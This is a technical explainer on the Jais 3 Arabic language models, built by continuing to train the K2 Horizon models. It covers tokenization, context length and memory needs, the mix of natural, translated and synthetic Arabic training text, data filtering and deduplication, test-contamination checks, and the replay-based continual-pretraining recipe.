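The K2 Team built the tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text into a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches its set size. Common words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. An Arabic letter takes two bytes in the usual encoding, so a tokenizer built from a sample with little Arabic may need a token for almost every letter. The K2 Team's 25.2-gigabyte sample included 5.9 gigabytes of Arabic and 9.9 gigabytes of English.

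Jais 3 therefore uses 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 4.17 for OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer. At the same price per token, a hosted service using cl100k would cost 2.2 times as much for the same Arabic answer. A window of 524,288 tokens holds about 282,000 Arabic words with Jais 3's tokenizer and 126,000 with cl100k. But cl100k dates from the time of GPT-4, and OpenAI's later tokenizers use fewer tokens for Arabic, so the gap between Jais 3 and current competitors is probably smaller.

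An efficient tokenizer also made the adaptation simpler, because Jais 3 needed no new tokens. When developers made an earlier Jais series from Meta's Llama 2, they had to add Arabic tokens to the vocabulary and train a new vector for each.

The 0.9B model has a smaller vocabulary of 64,256 tokens. With the full vocabulary, its two tables would have taken 770 million parameters, nearly as many as the 881 million in the rest of the model. The smaller vocabulary cuts this to 197 million, but the model has to process more tokens for the same text. The main-stage training data comes to 233.6 billion tokens with the smaller vocabulary, 16% more than the 201.5 billion with the full one.

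### How much text the models can take in

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can work with at once, counting both the user's material and the model's answer. *Jais 3* lists a window of 128K tokens for the 0.9B model and 512K for the other five, where K stands for 1,024. The launch announcement, in Gulf News' *UAE launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents*, wrongly gives all six models a window of 512,000 tokens. If the 16% difference holds for ordinary Arabic, the 0.9B model can take in roughly 60,000 words, enough for a long report but not for a large case file.

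K2 Horizon's pretraining used sequences of 8,192 tokens. The K2 Team then lengthened the sequences in steps to 32K, 128K and 512K tokens for the five larger models, but stopped at 128K for the 0.9B model so that it would fit in the memory of phones and similar devices. The models represent each token's position by rotating parts of its query and key by angles that depend on that position. The team also slowed these rotations to help keep distant positions distinguishable.

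Jais 3 inherited these windows, but its continual pretraining went back to sequences of 8,192 tokens, and only the later fine-tuning added long Arabic documents. The developers' long-document test in English uses sets of about 100,000 tokens, a fifth of the full window. An organisation that plans to give Jais 3 several hundred thousand tokens at once should first test whether the model can find facts placed throughout the material.

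### Memory

The earlier figures of 1.8 gigabytes for the smallest model and 750 for the largest left out the two vocabulary tables. With the tables included, the 16-bit weights take up more:

- 0.9B: 1.078 billion × 2 bytes = 2.2 gigabytes
- 7B: 8.999 billion × 2 bytes = 18.0 gigabytes
- 375B: 379.167 billion × 2 bytes = 758 gigabytes

A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. It keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again at every step. This store is called the attention cache, and it grows with each token. The 7B model has 36 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. One token therefore takes

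2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes,

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. At the full 524,288 tokens, the cache reaches 77.3 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the weights. It would be four times larger still if each of the 32 query heads (sets of queries that work in parallel) had its own keys and values, but in this design four heads share each set.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Attention cache at full context | Total |
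|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 2.2 GB | 7.5 GB | 9.7 GB |
| 7B | 18.0 GB | 77.3 GB | 95.3 GB |
| 32B | 69.6 GB | 137.4 GB | 207.0 GB |
| 375B | 758.3 GB | 131.0 GB | 889.3 GB |

These totals are for one conversation and leave out some working memory. With a 512K window, the 0.9B model would have needed a 30-gigabyte cache, far too much for a phone. Most conversations are much shorter than the limit. A 10,000-word Arabic contract takes 2.7 gigabytes of cache in the 7B model and would take 6.1 with a tokenizer as inefficient as cl100k.

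WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) describes the 0.9B as a model for watches and glasses and the 3.7B and 7B as models for phones. At 16 bits per parameter, the 7B is too large for most phones. Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes it small enough but less accurate, and IFM has published such compressed versions of K2 Horizon. The 4-bit version of the 375B takes up 230 gigabytes instead of 758, and its average score on three English-language tests is 0.7 points lower. The smaller models lose more accuracy. On a different set of tests, a common 4-bit format lowers the 7B's score by 2.1 points, the 3.7B's by 6.9 and the 0.9B's by 5.3. Others can compress Jais 3 in the same way, but they would have to measure for themselves how much accuracy it loses in Arabic, particularly in the dialects.

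### What is public

Each Jais 3 model has five published checkpoints. A company could take the one from the end of continual pretraining and fine-tune it itself, and a researcher could compare successive checkpoints to see when an ability appeared or declined.

K2 Horizon is more open than Jais 3, which came with only samples of its training data. The K2 Horizon release includes 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of training data. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data were still missing, and IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* listed the data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints as still to come. By November, the K2 Team's report linked to all of them.

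K2 Horizon is public except for two sets of training data, so an outside group could not repeat its training exactly. The K2 Team does not redistribute its multilingual pretraining data, which includes the Arabic. It also released programs for regenerating the mid-training data instead of the data itself. The Jais Team mixed this mid-training data into its own training. Xing nevertheless told Reuters that researchers could retrace K2 Horizon's development and reproduce its results, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The Jais Team likewise writes that every part of its starting point is public.

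The K2 Horizon models and Jais 3 share the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets users keep their changes private. Users who distribute a modified model must include the licence and the required notices. A bank could fine-tune Jais 3 on its own correspondence without having to publish the new model. The licence provides no warranty, so the bank would bear the risk of errors.

### Running the models locally

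vLLM and SGLang load the weights onto a server's processors, keep a separate cache for each conversation and process many requests together. They accept requests in the format that OpenAI's service uses, so an organisation can often connect existing software to a local model with few changes.

The 375B model needs several processors. Eight NVIDIA H200s, the processors on which IFM trained K2 Horizon, have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for the 16-bit weights and two full-length conversations. The 8-bit version of K2 Horizon stores parameters in blocks 128 wide. Each expert is 14 blocks wide, which doesn't divide evenly among four or eight processors, so the operator must place whole experts on different processors instead of splitting each one.

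Smaller models can run on personal computers. The K2 Team ran a 4-bit version of the 36B K2 Horizon model on a Mac Studio, where it generated 59.6 tokens per second and used at most 26.5 gigabytes of memory. In Arabic, that would be about 32 words per second, much faster than people read.

A ministry or company that runs a model locally can keep its documents in-house and use the model on a network with no internet connection. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas the supplier of a closed service may change or withdraw a model. Gulf News connects this with "sovereign AI", the policy of keeping important AI systems under national control. The organisation has to pay for the hardware and employ people to maintain and secure it. Those that don't want to do this can use K2 Horizon through hosting companies such as AWS and Nebius, but they then have to send their documents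 to the hosting company.

For many offices, the 32B model on a single H200 may be a reasonable compromise. The weights take up about 70 of the processor's 141 gigabytes of memory, leaving room for about 270,000 tokens of cache. Twenty people could use it at once, each with a conversation of about 7,000 Arabic words.

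## The Arabic text used for training

In the main stage of continual pretraining, all six models trained on the same text, which came to 201.5 billion tokens in the tokenizer that five of them share. Less than a fifth was Arabic that people had written for the web or published as literature. Language models had translated or generated more than twice as much. The Jais Team drew the mixture from a pool of 1.63 trillion tokens it had prepared, and *Jais 3* lists how much each source contributed.

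| Source | Content | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic web text | 83 snapshots of the web, 2013–2024 | 28.4 billion | 14.1% |
| Literature collections | Classical texts, poetry, news, religious scholarship | 9.7 billion | 4.8% |
| Translated reasoning | K2 Horizon's training data in Arabic | 30.9 billion | 15.3% |
| Dialect conversations | English conversations with dialect translations | 26.9 billion | 13.4% |
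| Arabizi | English text turned into Arabizi | 25.1 billion | 12.5% |
| Style rewrites | Arabic web pages in three new styles | 4.4 billion | 2.2% |
| Questions and answers | Generated from Arabic web pages and books | 1.4 billion | 0.7% |
| Partners' books | Arabic books | 11.9 billion | 5.9% |
| English documents | Finance and economics | 6.3 billion | 3.1% |
| Arabic chat data | Instructions and answers | 5.5 billion | 2.7% |
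| Small targeted sets | Vowel marks, web search, school exams | 0.6 billion | 0.3% |
| Replay | K2 Horizon's earlier training data | 50.4 billion | 25.0% |

Natural web text and literature make up 19% of the total, and the five translated or synthetic sources make up 44%. The partners' books are presumably natural Arabic too, which would raise the natural share to about 25%. The Jais Team counts 75% of the total as Arabic-side data, but some of that is English. The English halves of the dialect conversations account for about 6% of the total, and the finance documents, which came from an Arabic web crawl, were 99% English after filtering. Arabic itself therefore makes up about 66% of the total, or 133 billion tokens.

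The Jais Team says it used so much machine-made text because natural Arabic runs out long before the token budget is met. This must refer to suitable Arabic, because Jais 2 had 624 billion Arabic tokens for pretraining, according to its technical report, *Jais 2* (2026). K2 Horizon, the base model, had already trained on general Arabic text, and the Jais Team wanted data that would add what it lacked. The shortage of dialect text is clear, since the dialect collections curated for Jais 2 covered 17 varieties but came to only about 600 million tokens, a thousandth of its Arabic data.

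The largest Arabic source is a translation of 19 subsets of K2 Horizon's pretraining data, which cover reasoning, planning, question answering, instruction following and code. In a pilot, long mathematical derivations were often cut short, so the team reduced mathematics from 31% to about 14% of the text it planned to translate. Human raters gave the translations an average of 4.95 out of 5, but they saw only 50 short samples from a corpus of 17.6 million documents, so their ratings don't measure whether long derivations were translated in full.

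### Dialect text translated from English

Li told The National that open models tend to slip into MSA, so the team used more than one model to translate text into dialect. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, translated English conversations into a target dialect, and Jais 2 wrote a second version. A language model then scored both versions from 1 to 4 on dialect accuracy, meaning and naturalness, and the team filtered the text by these scores. A separate automatic check flagged unwanted switches into other languages.

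*AL-QASIDA* (2024) found the same drift towards MSA. The nine models it tested in eight national dialects usually answered in pure MSA. Cohere's Command models were better at dialect before they were trained to follow instructions than after, so this training may make a model worse at dialect.

Jais 2 was a sensible choice as a translator. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) compared language models on translation from English into MSA and 15 dialects. The 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did best, while several multilingual models reverted to MSA even when instructed to use a specific dialect. The researchers also rated 100 Egyptian translations from each of four models by hand. Jais 2 scored 94.6 out of 100 for meaning and 98.5 for dialect. EuroLLM, a European model, scored 93.0 for meaning but only 36.4 for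 dialect. A judge that gave one overall score might well have accepted EuroLLM's translations, which is a good reason to score dialect separately.

Egyptian was comparatively easy. Even the best models did poorly in Algerian, Iraqi, Libyan and Yemeni on automatic scores, which compare a translation with a human one. Some of the low scores reflect different but acceptable spellings. The test did not include GLM-5, and the models may have seen the test sentences in training.

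An automatic judge can also have the bias it is meant to detect. Jon and colleagues found that COMET, a widely used program for scoring translations, was strongly biased toward MSA over dialect. A language model prompted to deduct points for the wrong dialect agreed much better with the human ratings, although this comparison covered only four systems. The Jais Team's judge is closer to that language model than to COMET, but its scores still depend on how well it handles each dialect, and it probably handles Emirati or Yemeni less well than Egyptian.

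The 26.9 billion tokens in the table include English as well as dialect. Without the English halves and a portion written in Arabizi, 8 billion tokens of dialect in Arabic script remain, about 4% of the whole mixture. That is roughly 13 times as much as the curated dialect text for Jais 2, although tokens are counted differently for the two models. The natural web text contains an unknown amount of additional dialect.

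### Arabizi and rewritten web pages

The Jais Team made the Arabizi corpus by converting 30 billion tokens from TxT360, a large English text collection, into Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan Arabizi. The team calls this transliteration, but it must also involve translation, since "What do you want?" has to be put into Egyptian Arabic before it can be written as "3ayez eh?".

Arabizi, including that in the dialect conversations, makes up about 16% of the mixture, or 32 billion tokens. That is more than the natural Arabic web text and about four times the dialect conversations in Arabic script. All of the Arabizi is machine-generated, so its value depends on how closely it resembles what people type.

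People's spelling of romanized Arabic varies a lot, but not at random. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of Algerian comments that found 69 spellings of the phrase for "God willing". Yet Algerians wrote its *sh* sound as "ch", as in French, about ten times as often as "sh". Keleg and colleagues found systematic differences between countries for several other letters. A generator that always chose one spelling would give a model too little variation to learn from, while one that varied the letters freely would train it on spelling patterns that nobody uses.

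Moroccan Darija is the only Maghrebi variety in the Arabizi corpus, and it also dominated the existing data for the region. Algerian and Tunisian writers use different spelling conventions and some different words, so the corpus probably represents their writing less well.

The subject matter of the Arabizi training text also differs from what people usually write in Arabizi. Keleg and colleagues surveyed 189 Arabic speakers, and those who liked Arabizi mainly valued it for quick, informal messages and for mixing languages without changing keyboards. They would rarely use it for the kind of article found in an English web collection. In the five countries with enough answers to compare, more people said their use of Arabizi had fallen since they began texting than said it had risen. The researchers recruited through social media and research mailing lists, so the sample does not represent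 the general population. Still, the survey raises doubts about giving Arabizi so large a share, unless the dialect words a model learns in Latin letters also help it in Arabic script.

The style rewrites address a different shortage, the lack of informal writing. Alibaba's Qwen model rewrote Arabic web passages in formal, humorous and simplified styles. About 88% of the humorous text was in dialect. Because the passages were originally written in Arabic, the rewrites keep local subjects that text translated from English lacks.

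For the question-and-answer set, a model wrote questions and answers about web pages and about books from the Egyptian publisher Hindawi. In the web part, 17.5% of the tokens are new, because each question comes with the passage it is about. The team repeated the passages to show Jais 3 the same facts in another form.

### Filters that discarded good Arabic

Web crawls contain menus, advertisements, hotel listings and broken pages, so developers use automatic rules to discard documents unlikely to be useful. The Jais Team's Arabic filter has 23 rules, which check features such as word length, repeated lines and the proportion of Arabic letters. It removed a quarter of the natural web documents. Older crawl snapshots were much noisier, and the filter removed 25–44% of documents from the 2014–2017 snapshots, compared with about 14% from those of 2023–2024.

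The same settings did serious damage elsewhere, as the team found when it read samples of the rejected documents.

| Corpus | Removed by default rules | Removed by adjusted rules | A main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel-marked text | 33.8% | 0.27% | Classical passages without full stops |
| Dialect conversations | 12% | 0.8% | Legitimate repetition |
| Arabizi | 100% | 4.6% | No Arabic letters |
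| Literature | 21.3% | 4.3% | Function words with vowel marks |
| Search records | 66.3% | 0.36% | English reasoning |

The function-word rule failed on Arabic text written with full vowel marks. Ordinary prose contains many function words, such as "from", "in" and "that", while a price list contains few, so the filter counted 55 common Arabic ones and rejected documents that had too few. Its list spelled the words without vowel marks, as people normally write them. The word for "from" is من, which is two characters long. In fully marked text it is مِنْ, which is four characters long because a computer stores each mark as a separate character. The filter compared the two strings and found no match. It missed the other function words in the same way, so it found almost none in a page of good prose.

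This rule alone rejected 56% of a collection of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. The fix was to count words in a temporary copy with the vowel marks removed and leave the training text unchanged.

A rule against text in capitals also failed, because Arabic has no capital letters. An acronym such as CNN or OPEC may contain the only letters in a paragraph that can be upper or lower case, so the program measured such paragraphs as 100% capitals. The rule removed 22.4% of one news source's documents as a result. The program also matched a word on a list of offensive words inside *zabūn*, an ordinary word for "customer". Correcting that mistake recovered 76.4% of the dialect documents that the list had removed.

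For the dialect conversations, the team switched off nine filter rules after reading rejected samples and finding them overwhelmingly valid. Some of these rules were against repetition, a common fault in machine-generated text. Switching off rules lowers the removal rate without improving the text, so a low rate does not prove that a corpus is good. The quality of the dialect corpus now depends mostly on the translation judge. The replay data had a different check, for records in which the assistant might claim to be another company's model.

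### Removing duplicates

A page that appears hundreds of times in a crawl takes up training time and encourages the model to memorise it. Exact copies are easy to find, but a copy with a new date or headline requires a measure of similarity. The Jais Team's program cuts each document into overlapping pieces of 13 characters. If two documents have the sets of pieces *A* and *B*, their similarity is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in the two together:

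*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Comparing every pair among millions of documents would take too long, so the program uses a shortcut called MinHash. Each of its 128 functions converts every piece of a document's text into an effectively random number, and the program stores only the smallest number from each function. For any one function, two documents have the same smallest number with probability *J*, because every piece in their combined set is equally likely to produce the smallest number.

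For most sources, the program arranges the stored numbers in nine groups of 13. It marks two documents as possible duplicates if all 13 numbers agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − *J*¹³)⁹.

The program has a 99.8% chance of marking two documents as duplicates if they are 95% similar, 69% if they are 85% similar and 8% if they are 70% similar. It then links the marked pairs into clusters and keeps one document from each. It removed 23.5% of the literature documents and 53.6% of the English finance documents, but 0.2% of the dialect conversations.

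Links can also put documents that aren't duplicates in the same cluster. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together, even if A and C have little in common. On Arabic Wikipedia, which the team used in the later cooldown, the standard procedure would have removed 63,485 articles. One cluster joined 12,706 articles about Moroccan villages, most likely because these short articles follow the same template. The team compared pairs directly, found six true duplicates, and removed only those.

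The team also had to decide which part of a record to compare. In the search records, long Wikipedia passages dominated the comparison even when the questions and answers differed. The default procedure would have deleted 2,177 search records, nearly all wrongly. After the team excluded the Wikipedia passages from the comparison, the procedure deleted one record. For the dialect conversations, the team compared the English and Arabic halves together so that two translations of the same conversation could both stay.

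### Searching for test questions in the training text

If a test question and its answer appear in the training text, a model may answer correctly from memory. The Jais Team looked for such questions with a program from the Allen Institute for AI. The program removes vowel marks and common spelling differences, then searches for matching runs of eight tokens, a little over four Arabic words. It scores the overlap in the question, the answer and any accompanying passage, giving rare sequences more weight.

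The search covered 149.4 million lines of pretraining data, each holding one document or conversation, and 111,089 of them matched something in the tests. Most matches were harmless, because they were verses of the Qur'an, hadith or standard instructions that appear in thousands of documents as well as in the tests. One such passage matched 11,485 documents. The team kept 95,400 of these harmless lines and removed the other 15,689, about one in every 9,500 lines searched. Poetry tests accounted for much of the overlap.

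The program also removed 1,952 lines from the cooldown data and 3,272 examples from the fine-tuning data. Its search of the cooldown data did not cover three English tests, HellaSwag, ARC and DROP, because it did not have their files. The cooldown data includes training questions from those tests.

A search for matching words cannot find a question that has been reworded. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's seat of government?" ask for the same fact but share no run of eight tokens. Translation removes the overlap, and two independent translations of an English question into Arabic may be worded differently. This matters for Jais 3 because much of its training text began in English, and some Arabic tests are translations of English ones.

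The Jais Team acknowledges that its search for test questions in the training data misses translated and paraphrased ones. The dialect conversations are partly protected because each record includes the English original, so if that original matches an English test, the translation is removed too. The Arabizi and translated reasoning records include no English original to check.

Training on translated test questions can raise a model's scores on the original test. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a large exam-style test, and then tested them on the English originals. Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama's from 33.2% to 43.1%, and the other two improved less. Two common methods that use a model's behaviour to detect contamination, meaning test questions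 in its training data, mostly missed it. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) had already found the same weakness in a method that has a model complete fragments of the test.

Abbas and colleagues deliberately exposed their models to the questions, in some cases to the entire test, and the models with more exposure also had more training overall. A few stray questions among billions of tokens would have a much smaller effect. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about small leads on translated tests, but it is not evidence that Jais 3's scores are inflated.

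### Is building an Arabic model a translation exercise?

Ashish Koshy, the chief executive of Inception42, said at the launch that building an Arabic language model "is not a translation exercise" and that it meant training on the dialects people actually speak, the way they write and the culture of the language. WAM's *MBZUAI, Inception42 launch Jais 3 Arabic AI models* (2026) carries his full statement.

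Koshy's claim is hard to defend as a description of this training stage. Text translated from English makes up about 35% of the mixture and just over half of its Arabic. Most of the added dialect text was machine-translated rather than written by speakers of those dialects. The claim is easier to defend if K2 Horizon's pretraining counts too, since that probably included far more Arabic than this stage did. Also in Koshy's favor, more than half of the translated text is in dialect or Arabizi, which simply translating English data into MSA would not have produced.

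There are good reasons to train on translated text. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages and trained models of about 2 billion parameters on the translations. In five European languages, these models needed about 72% fewer tokens to match models trained on natural web text. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) reports strong results for a similar approach that included Arabic. Translation can also supply material that is scarce in a language, such as the worked reasoning in the Jais 3 mixture.

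The gain in the European experiment may come from better source text, because the English pages had passed a stricter quality filter than the natural pages in the other languages. Many of the tests were also translations from English, which favours models trained on translated text. When Idahl and colleagues used tests written in Norwegian, the models trained on natural text were better at completing idioms and answering a broadcaster's quiz questions. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) found that Indonesian and Tamil models trained on translations and then on natural text often beat those trained on natural text alone, but that they needed more natural text for tasks that depend on culture, such as recognising abusive language.

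Machine judges may fail to detect what a text lacks. In the European experiment, a language model rated the translation-trained models' writing at least as fluent as the others', but human readers preferred the models trained on natural text in five of six languages, though some of the human comparisons were very small. The Jais Team relied on a machine judge to assess the naturalness of its dialect text, so a peculiarity that GLM-5, Jais 2 and the judge all accept could pass into Jais 3 undetected.

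The team's trials for this stage varied the amount of replay, the learning rate and the batch size, so they don't show how Jais 3 would have performed with less translated Arabic. If translation did cause a weakness, it would most likely show up in idioms and local knowledge. Li told Khaleej Times that the leading closed models are still ahead on depth of cultural knowledge, but their developers also have far more computing power and data.

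## Continued training on Arabic without losing earlier abilities

The Jais Team used its 201.5 billion tokens of text to continue pretraining each K2 Horizon model. Continual pretraining uses the same next-token prediction and penalty as the original pretraining, but it changes parameters that already hold what the model learned from trillions of earlier tokens.

An adjustment that improves the model's predictions for an Arabic poem may make it worse at writing Python. If the new text contains no Python, the penalty does not reflect that decline. Such declines can build up over thousands of updates, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Jais Team cites Swallow, a project that adapted a model to Japanese, raising its scores in Japanese but lowering them in English.

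K2 Horizon could lose more abilities than a model that has only been through pretraining, because training on Arabic web pages does not exercise its ability to follow instructions, reason through problems or call software tools. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which further training on a series of new tasks eroded the general ability, instruction following and safety training of finished models. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports only low to moderate forgetting after continual pretraining on specialised subjects, and slightly less in larger models. Jais 3 falls between these cases, because its training resembled pretraining but started from finished models.

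### Why English helps a model learn Arabic

Replaying earlier training data limits forgetting and can also help with the new language. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic, Basque and Indonesian, with and without English. When they included English, it made up 20% of the tokens.

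They used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average penalty, to measure how well each model predicted new text. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. They also gave the models an Arabic school-exam test and a pattern test that uses no ordinary language. A pattern prompt might contain "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", followed by a new list. The model has to work out from the examples that the answer is the largest number.

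| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity in Arabic | Arabic exam test | Pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 4.36 | 32.45% | 44.67% |
| Arabic only | 2.12 | 32.67% | 23.80% |
| Arabic with English throughout | 2.09 | 34.34% | 32.60% |
| Arabic with English in the first tenth | 2.00 | 34.53% | 39.66% |

Leaving English out of the continued training hardly affected how well the model predicted Arabic text, but it badly damaged the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. It also removed nearly all of the small gain on the exam test. The effect on exams was larger in Basque, where the model scored 34.14% with English and 28.89% without.

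Most of the damage happened very early in training. In the Basque run without English, the pattern score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and never fully recovered. By the hundredth step, the parameters had moved seven times as far from their starting values as in the run with English. This explains why including English only in the first tenth of training worked about as well as including it throughout.

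The lesson applies less strongly to Jais 3. About 2% of K2 Horizon's pretraining data was Arabic, compared with less than 0.005% of Llama 2's, so the change of language was much less abrupt for Jais 3. Elhady and colleagues found that English data added less than a point to the Basque exam scores of Llama 3.1, which was already better at Basque. Jais 3 probably needed replay mainly to protect its English, programming, reasoning and tool use.

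### The training recipe

The Jais Team trained all the parameters of each model. LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original parameters unchanged and trains a smaller set of added ones. This limits forgetting but can also limit learning. In the Basque experiments, LoRA preserved most of the pattern score but raised the exam score by only 0.6 points.

AdamW, the program that updates the parameters, works from gradients. The gradient for a parameter measures how the penalty would change if that parameter increased slightly. For each parameter *w*, AdamW keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. Leaving out small corrections, each update is

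*w* ← *w* − η(*m*/√*v* + λ*w*),

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, a weak pull towards zero. The ratio *m*/√*v* usually lies between −1 and 1. At the 7B model's learning rate of 0.00003, one update therefore seldom moves a parameter by much more than 0.00003.

The team discarded the averages saved with K2 Horizon and started new ones. The first few values of *m* and *v* are computed from very little data, so the team raised the learning rate gradually over the first 48 updates (30 for the 375B model). In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues found that skipping this warm-up caused a temporary jump in the penalty. The length of the warm-up made little difference after 50 billion tokens.

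After the warm-up, the learning rate for all six models stayed constant until the cooldown, at a tenth of the highest rate in K2 Horizon's pretraining. This is a cautious choice. When Ibrahim and colleagues adapted a small English model to German, holding the rate at a tenth of its earlier peak caused the least forgetting but also the least learning of German. They recommend raising the rate again and using replay to control the forgetting. The Jais Team says its own trials confirmed its learning rates and batch sizes, but gives no figures for them.

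The 7B model shows how small the whole stage was. Each update used 2,400 sequences of 8,192 tokens:

2,400 × 8,192 = 19,660,800 tokens per update

201.5 billion ÷ 19,660,800 ≈ 10,249 updates

The team reports 10,248 updates, and the difference comes from rounding the token total. The 375B model processed 33.6 million tokens per update, so it needed only 6,004 updates for the same text.

According to *K2-Horizon*, the 7B model's original pretraining took 1.1 million updates on 21.92 trillion tokens, so the 201.5 billion new tokens added only 0.92%. The updates were also smaller. The number of updates multiplied by the learning rate is about 0.31 for the new stage, less than a thousandth of the 330 for the original pretraining. This comparison is crude because many updates cancel each other out, but it shows how lightly the Jais Team adjusted the model.

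### How much earlier data to replay

A quarter of the main-stage tokens were replay data from the last two stages of K2 Horizon's mid-training. The Arabic conversations in the mixture also gave the model practice in answering users. K2 Horizon's reinforcement learning came after mid-training, so replay gave less direct protection to skills the model gained only during reinforcement learning.

The team compared 90/10, 75/25 and 50/50 mixtures of new data and replay. It chose 75/25 as the best balance between learning Arabic and keeping K2 Horizon's existing abilities. It did not publish any scores or losses from the comparison, the size of the trial models or the length of the runs, so outsiders cannot tell whether 75/25 was clearly better or 90/10 was nearly as good.

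Ibrahim and colleagues published figures for a similar comparison. They took a model with 405 million parameters, pretrained on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, and trained it on another 200 billion tokens, mixing German text and replay in different proportions. The table shows the average penalty, or loss, on each kind of text after this training. Before the German training, the loss on the English collection was 2.17.

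| Replay | English loss | German loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |

Even 1% replay prevented about half of the forgetting. Raising replay from 10% to 25% lowered the English loss by 0.13 and raised the German loss by 0.03. Going on to 50% lowered the English loss by a further 0.09 and raised the German loss by a further 0.06. If both languages count equally, 50% is very slightly the best, but a developer who cares mainly about the new language has good reason to stop at 25%.

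Replay also takes computing time. With a fixed amount of new text, making replayed data 25% of the training mix means processing 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times as many tokens, and a 50% share means processing twice as many. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on sequences of languages, and one sequence included Arabic. A 25% share was a better use of extra computation than a larger model, but raising the share to 50% was not.

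A fixed share still gives as much replay to subjects the model remembers well as to those it is losing. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead filled each batch with new and old examples chosen by how much the model could still learn from the new ones and how much it had forgotten of the old. When they adapted a 12-billion-parameter model to German, replay settled at 24% of the training data without a set target. That is close to the Jais 3 share, but they also found that the best share depends on the model and the subject.

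### The cooldown

At a constant learning rate, the parameters keep shifting with each new batch. The cooldown let them settle by lowering the rate linearly to a tenth of its main-stage value, which took 177 updates for the 7B model. The cooldown data was chosen to prepare the model for fine-tuning and came to 3.47 billion tokens, less than 2% of the main stage's total.

| Cooldown data | Language | Tokens | Share |
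|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Arabic and English | 1.64 billion | 47.4% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | Arabic | 0.61 billion | 17.5% |
| Synthetic multiple-choice questions | Arabic and English | 0.17 billion | 5.0% |
| Synthetic knowledge texts and questions | English | 0.15 billion | 4.3% |
| Training questions from three English tests | English | 0.03 billion | 0.8% |
| Replay | English | 0.87 billion | 25.0% |

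Half of the conversations include a reasoning trace, and more than half are multiple-choice questions. The team took factual Arabic text from Wikipedia. The standard web filter would have removed 38% of the articles, but only about 0.2% of that text was junk, so the team did not use the filter. One of its rules, meant to catch notices asking readers to turn on JavaScript, matched every use of the Arabic word for JavaScript.

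Wrong answers in the synthetic knowledge set are a more serious problem. A language model wrote the set's questions and answers, which cover 47 subjects at four levels, from high school to researcher. A larger model audited the set and estimated that 18.6% of the answers were wrong. The error rate was about 10% for high-school humanities and 75% for researcher-level abstract algebra and physics.

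The team repaired 22,577 answers and deleted 23,667, but it estimates that at least 9% of the remaining 142,000, or about 13,000, are still wrong. The audit's estimate implies that only about 31,000 were wrong to begin with, fewer than the 46,000 the team repaired or deleted. The judge must have missed many errors, or some of the repairs were wrong too. The set is a tiny part of the training text, so it probably did little harm to the model's general knowledge. Dropping the researcher-level mathematics and physics would have been safer.

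In the synthetic multiple-choice questions, the correct option is too often the longest. For example, a question about which organ filters the blood might offer "the lungs", "the stomach", "the skin" and "the kidneys, which remove waste and excess water". With four options, the correct one should be the longest about 25% of the time. In these sets it is the longest in 38–57% of the questions, so a model could get that many right by always picking the longest option, without knowing the subject.

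The team left this bias in place because removing it would have meant rewriting the options. The bias is unlikely to inflate results on the Arabic benchmark that served as a source for the questions. The correct option there is the longest less often than chance, so a model that had learned to pick the longest option would lose points. But the questions also imitate the format of well-known tests, and practice with a format can raise scores without adding knowledge.

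### Training losses and machine time

The Jais Team trained the 3.7B and 7B models on Cerebras CS-2 computers and the other four on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). The table gives losses from the end of each stage and times for the main stage only.

| Model | Hardware | Machine time | Main-stage loss | Cooldown loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | NVIDIA H100 | 1,800 GPU hours | 1.54 | 1.22 |
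| 3.7B | Cerebras CS-2 | 3,300 system hours | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| 7B | Cerebras CS-2 | 4,700 system hours | 1.49 | 1.21 |
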